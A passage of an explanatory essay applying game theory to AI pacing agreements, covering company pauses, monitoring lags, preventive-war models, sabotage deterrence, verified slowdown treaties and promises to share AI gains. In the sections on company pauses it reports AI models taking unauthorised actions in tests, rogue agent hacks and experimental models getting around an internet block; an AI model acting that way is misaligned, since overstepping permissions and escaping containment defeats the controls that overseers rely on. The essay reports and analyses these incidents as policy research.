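A company that punished a breach by racing forever would hurt itself too. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be worth 0.345 instead of 0.400, so they would have reason to forgive the breach and start pacing again. But a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. The threat is subgame perfect because neither company gains by slowing down alone once both are racing, but subgame perfection doesn't rule out an agreement to stop racing together.

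Fudenberg and Koh also describe an equilibrium that does not rely on the threat to race. It is a Markov equilibrium, meaning that each company's choice depends only on the current positions of the two companies and the safety threshold, not on who broke a promise. A company that has fallen behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. Once they are level, both let safety work catch up if necessary and then pace. At hazards of 0.5 or more, cheating is not worthwhile because it brings only a temporary lead and a period of danger. However, this equilibrium assumes that the companies see each other's progress immediately. If they see it after a lag and the hazard is between the two boundaries, Fudenberg and Koh's proof relies on the threat to race.

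Even without a lag, companies may be too far ahead of the threshold to start pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, the payoff formulas imply that two companies that are level with each other will race unless safety work can catch up within about 0.12 time units. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, and the model does not determine which will occur. It also makes several assumptions that may not hold:

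- There are only two companies. With more, any one that preferred racing could end the agreement, and Chinese developers would limit how long American companies could slow down.
- A disaster ends both companies' profits, and they agree on how likely it is. A company that put the hazard at 0.3 would race even if its rival put it at 0.9.
- Safety work advances at a fixed speed. A company that moves staff from product development to safety could raise that speed, which would favour pacing.
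- The top speed of development is fixed too. If AI accelerates AI research, a small lead could grow, and cheating would become more attractive.

### What companies promised in 2026

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories at the time worked at leading AI companies and included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement noted that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

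The statement's signers did not promise to slow down, but it may still have changed what companies expect of one another. Those expectations matter if companies could either pace their development or race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, access similar to an employee's so that they could check whether the companies kept their commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis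 of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and its evaluators have since begun work. Fudenberg and Koh give embedded evaluators as an example of how to shorten the monitoring lag. But evaluators at Anthropic shorten it only for those watching Anthropic. They remove some of Anthropic's opportunity to cheat, but Anthropic still cannot see what its rivals are doing unless they have evaluators too. Amodei wants governments to require such evaluators, and acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

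The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, called for similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. How much auditors shorten the monitoring lag will depend on how often they inspect unreleased models and whether anyone outside the company learns what they find.

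### What companies did

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed some of their work since the summer.

| When | Company | What it did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks | Its models took unauthorised actions in tests |
| August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
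| September | OpenAI | Suspended training of advanced models for 11 days | Experimental models got around an internet block |
| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks | A decision to require better security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Concern about AI improving itself too quickly |

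OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that after the August pause, the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards. The later suspension, which ended on 1 October, lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments and stronger containment the company adopted for training.

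A company whose models have just escaped their test environment has good reason to stop and repair that environment, whatever its rivals do. The summer pauses are therefore weak evidence that companies will restrain themselves for the sake of an agreement. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

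Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence, because Amodei says no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. The delay also gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If such work speeds up safety progress, it also makes later restraint easier to sustain.

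The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended. Lotz reports that Anthropic calls it experimental, and Amodei says it may lengthen. The short wait is close to Schelling's advice to start small, since Anthropic risks little if no other company follows. But small steps build trust only if rivals respond with steps of their own, and Anthropic has not made a longer wait conditional on that.

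Companies have kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These releases did not break a pledge, because none of the September statements ruled them out, but they show that support for pacing has not yet produced a common limit on frontier models.

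By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Pausing releases can protect the public, but it does not stop development. It may also lengthen the monitoring lag, because rivals learn less about what a company has built. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

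### Whether pacing protects the largest companies

Critics such as the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Their concern finds some support in Amodei's September essay, which argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

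Pacing can serve the companies' interests and still reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lasts only because the companies expect to profit from it. Whether pacing shuts out newcomers depends on the rule. A limit on the most advanced AI systems restrains the leaders and lets others catch up, as the trailing company does in the model. Licences or expensive tests for every developer would favour companies that can easily afford them. Competitors who set a limit privately could also use it to avoid competing, so there is reason for a government to supervise any agreement.

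A limit on the frontier would also test whether the leading companies are willing to let others catch up. Amodei argues that Anthropic influences the industry more when it is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could still influence others from second place, as Amodei admits. If so, Anthropic would lose less by waiting for its rivals than its commercial position alone suggests.

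### What outsiders can tell about compliance

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model and can test how capable it is. They usually cannot see when the company trained that model, what stronger models the company has, or what it would have done without a pledge. A new release may come from training that finished before a slowdown, and a company may make rapid progress internally during a gap between releases.

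Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The public has no earlier training schedule to compare with the pause.

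Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it were secretly racing ahead. A third thought the company would not risk its reputation on a fake pause unless superintelligence were only months away. That exception is another case of the last-period problem, in which reputation restrains a company less because it has little time left to benefit from a good one.

Embedded evaluators could check whether a company had slowed down by examining its training records and use of computing power. To show that it had delayed a particular model, they would also need a copy of its plan from before it announced the delay. Rivals would need to hear the result quickly enough to respond, even if the evaluators kept technical details confidential.

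## How states can make AI agreements hold while power is shifting

A government can order an AI company to admit inspectors, but no higher authority can order a powerful government to admit them. An agreement between states lasts only while each prefers keeping it to breaking it. Such agreements are hardest to sustain during a power transition, when one state's bargaining strength is rising relative to another's, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms once it is stronger.

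Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that a shift in power can lead to war even when both states know each other's strength and motives exactly. War is destructive, so some peaceful division of whatever they are disputing would leave both better off. The declining state may still attack, even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack it later, because the peace it would have to accept once weaker is bad enough to make war now preferable.

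### How a loss of power can lead to war

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. They value the next period at 0.9 of the current one, so the stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war gives the winner all future prizes and reduces each side's total payoff by 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war in any later period with probability only 0.3.

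War now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the declining state. A war later would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the rising state will then offer terms worth exactly 2, or 0.2 per period. Today, the rising state can give up at most all of today's prize, which is worth 1. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is less than 6, so the declining state attacks.

The war leaves both states worse off than an enforceable deal would. The rising state expects only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from the war, so the two get 8 between them instead of 10. If a court could enforce a permanent division of 0.7 to 0.3, the declining state would get 7 and the rising state 3. Without such a court, the rising state would reopen the deal a period later.

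| Declining state's later chance of winning | War now | Best peaceful offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 2.80 | War |
| 0.60 | 6 | 5.50 | War |
| 0.68 | 6 | 6.22 | Peace |

In Fearon's notation, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the discount factor and c is the declining state's cost of war. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the dividing line between attacking and not attacking is about 0.656. Raising c to 4 only moves the line to about 0.62, because a higher c makes war less attractive now but also lets the rising state demand more later.

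Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows more generally that bargaining fails if power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Powell also assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, which changes the result for destructive wars. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize and the states are very patient, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning will drop by more than 0.25. If fighting destroys half, no drop is large enough. Preventive war between nuclear powers is therefore much less likely than Fearon's numbers suggest, though a state may still consider attacks it expects to stay limited.

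### What a sudden AI lead would change

If AI took over AI research and one country's systems improved greatly within months, the shift in power could resemble the fall from 0.7 to 0.3. The country's rivals would have little time to act, and no promise about how it would use its later strength would reassure them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument in this way and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

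It is less clear how much military power such a lead would bring. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a better model does not build drones, and that manufacturing, energy and supply chains also determine who would win. But a declining state acts on how much power it believes its rival will gain. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that raised the possibility that Beijing would move against Taiwan before the advantage became durable.

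The theory has some historical support. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not guarantee that it would show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk one. The theory also predicts that rising states will avoid war and wait. However, *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war.

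Slower change makes peace easier. Suppose the fall from 0.7 to 0.3 takes ten periods, at 0.04 per period. If we extend Fearon's model to cover these periods and solve it by backward induction, the rising state can always offer enough to prevent an attack. It gives up 0.96 of the prize in the first period and a little less in each one after that, down to 0.60 in the tenth. It keeps 0.8 for itself only after the shift is complete. Pacing AI development could also make peace easier, even if the same country ended up ahead.

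Shared control helps if it gives the weaker side a say over later terms. In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps the surplus. With the numbers above, it would then attack only if its later chance of winning fell below about 0.456. A fall to 0.3 would still lead to war, so a veto over how to divide the benefits might not be enough. Joint control of the most powerful systems would go further, because it would limit the shift in power itself.

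The rising state can also hand over gains in advance. In the sudden case, an asset worth more than 3.2 would raise the declining state's peaceful payoff from 2.8 to above the 6 it expects from war. The rising state could give up as much as 5.2 and still do better than by fighting. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. For AI, the asset might be computing capacity on the declining state's territory, but the rising state must not be able to switch it off later.

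Handing over sources of power can create the same problem in reverse. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Selling advanced chips to a rival similarly strengthens it in the next negotiation. Powell finds that a series of small concessions need not lead to war, but a concession that causes a sudden jump in power can.

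### Whether a state would carry out a threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose deterring any state from seeking AI dominance with threats to sabotage its projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that states already largely have the capacity for it. The attacks range from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks on power supplies and missile strikes on data centres.

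Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage could still be useful after deterrence has failed, because it might stop the rival project. A state might therefore choose to go through with it, depending on the risk of escalation. Suppose the state values its future at 5 if the project fails and at 2 if it succeeds, and a wider conflict would reduce either value by 20.

| | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of escalation | Expected gain | Expected cost |
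|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 50% | 3% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Missile strike | 80% | 25% | 2.4 | 5 |

With these illustrative numbers, the covert attack passes the subgame test and the missile strike does not. The rival can work this out too, so it will protect its project against hacking and discount the threat of missiles. But if the attacker expects the project to threaten the attacker's survival, stopping it is worth much more, and even a missile strike may be credible.

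Sabotage may also only delay a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed a significant share of Iran's uranium centrifuges but only delayed the programme. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) argue that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak because a missile launch is visible and the retaliation devastating, whereas AI progress is hard to observe and an attack on it may fail. A state that cannot tell how far its rival has progressed may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

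*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these problems and recommends that states agree on which projects count as destabilising, make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that deterrence does not require perfect information or an exact threshold, because a state that is unsure where the threshold is has reason to stay away from it.

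The threat of sabotage works better for deterring a reckless sprint than for governing steady progress. If AI improves gradually, each step may be too small to justify the risk of an attack, and the state making the threat can fall far behind without ever acting. Inspections would help, but a state that allows them has already accepted much of what a negotiated slowdown requires. The threat is therefore more useful for getting states to negotiate than for replacing an agreement.

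### How a verified slowdown would work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours a negotiated slowdown. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives two examples of a suitable deal: the group's own Plan A and an agreement drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block a model once it reaches a dangerous level of capability. Inspectors can count chips, but capability is easier to dispute, as the disagreement over Anthropic's research threshold showed.

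*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above a set amount of computation and monitors smaller ones. Members would register all AI chip clusters except small ones, keep them in monitored facilities and let inspectors verify their use. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI applications.

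Some breaches would be detected sooner than others. Inspectors at a declared data centre could notice a prohibited training run while it was under way. A secret data centre could take months to find, although its chips, construction and electricity use would leave traces in supply records and satellite images. Research on better algorithms is the hardest to detect, because a few people can do it with little equipment. Western intelligence failed for years to discover the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, until defectors exposed it.

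The lead a party gains by cheating depends on how long it goes undetected and how fast its research moves. Suppose an agreement holds development to half its normal speed, and one party secretly continues at full speed. If inspectors take six months to detect this, the violator gains a lead equal to three months of normal progress. If AI has tripled the speed of its research, the same delay gives it a lead of 15 months. Inspections that are fast enough today may be too slow once AI does most of the research, so the parties would have to speed them up before then.

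The response to a breach also has to be credible. The draft lets members take protective action, from trade restrictions and sanctions to sabotage and, in extreme cases, military force. Force carries the same escalation risk as any other strike. A threat to resume development is more believable, because a state that finds it has fallen behind will want to catch up. That threat deters cheating only if the violator's lead is still small enough for the others to close.

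Much of this is still hypothetical because the world lacks the tools to pace AI across the frontier, as *Pacing the Frontier* pointed out in July.

### Whether to pause before China agrees

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much the United States should do before it has a deal with China. According to Bauschard, Amodei's September essay holds that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei had made a similar argument in a ChinaTalk interview, suggesting that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety. He wants chip export controls to preserve that lead.

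Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The project therefore calls for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

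Much of the dispute is about how much time safety requires. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That may be too long for the United States to take alone, since *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead in research at only a few months. Measures such as a waiting period before new models contribute to AI research would not provide the extra year or two. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

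Parrack nevertheless thinks the United States has enough of a lead to pace, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might allow it to do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could then use part of its lead for safety and still keep up. This depends on export controls continuing to work and on China not stealing American models. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also says in his second essay that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

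Export controls preserve American leverage but make a joint slowdown look like a trap to China. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The policy observer Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while seeking to widen the American lead. Fearon's model supports part of this complaint. If China expects a slowdown to freeze its position while American power keeps growing, it has little reason to believe it will get favourable terms later.

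Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal. The credibility of that threat also needs testing, since the restrictions would hurt American companies and consumers too.

If the United States paused AI development first, it would reveal more about its intentions than a speech would, because it would be giving up progress. The pause would also limit the growth of American power that China fears. But it would show only what the United States wants now, and China could gain by prolonging the talks while it caught up. A pause with a fixed end date, renewable only if China accepted inspections, would still convey most of the same information and give China less reason to stall.

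The two positions may be closer than they look. Amodei rejected a pause in November, but on 7 December *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support one as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Both sides can therefore accept a joint pause, but they disagree about whether America should stop first.

### What current diplomacy binds anyone to

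In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network without instructions, for example, Washington could explain before Beijing retaliated. But a hotline does not limit what either country develops or give inspectors access, and the government that had the incident must still choose to call.

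The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would seek a Manchester Compact on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The proposed compact, which does not yet bind anyone, would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could shorten the monitoring lag if governments made them duties with deadlines and rights of access. If the compact only stated principles, each government would judge its own compliance.

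### Promises to share the gains

Governments and companies also make promises to people whose bargaining power may decline. Workers have leverage because they can strike, employers need their labour, and governments need their taxes. If AI could do most of their work, this leverage would shrink. A promise to share the profits afterwards would then have the same problem as the rising state's promise of restraint, because workers would have less power to enforce it.

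In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain why elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote. The threat of revolution forced elites to offer something, but such threats were temporary, and everyone could foresee that elites would stop redistributing income once the danger had passed. Extending the vote made the offer credible because it changed who would decide on taxes later. Powell finds the same mechanism in their model as in preventive war.

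The model also implies that where the threat of revolution is constant, elites can make credible promises without extending the vote, because they have to keep redistributing. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this helps explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. People who are about to lose their leverage can't rely on such promises, so they need a lasting share of power or property while they can still insist on it.

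OpenAI's cap on investor profits shows how a promise without such protection can change. When OpenAI created a profit-making company in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The promise was easy to make while such profits were remote, and the public it was meant to benefit had no vote on changing it.

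By 2025, OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was making it harder to raise money, and part of a $40 billion funding round depended on a new corporate structure. OpenAI abolished the cap that October. It argued that the cap had made sense in a world with one dominant AI developer but not in one with many. The growth in the number of developers counts as new information, but it was foreseeable that investors' wish for larger returns would tempt OpenAI to drop the cap.

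In exchange, the nonprofit received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. This left it with a much smaller claim on the very largest profits, because the old arrangement would have given it every further dollar once all investors had reached their caps, and a 26% shareholder gets only 26 cents of each. But the nonprofit now owns shares, which OpenAI would find harder to take back than a promise about distant profits.

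The public does not own those shares. The nonprofit's directors decide how to spend the money, and people who lose their jobs to AI cannot demand a payment from the nonprofit. A government that wanted to give them a firmer claim could put shares in a public fund before the profits arrive and pay dividends to every citizen under a fixed rule. Later governments might still take money from the fund, but they would have to cut dividends that voters were already receiving.
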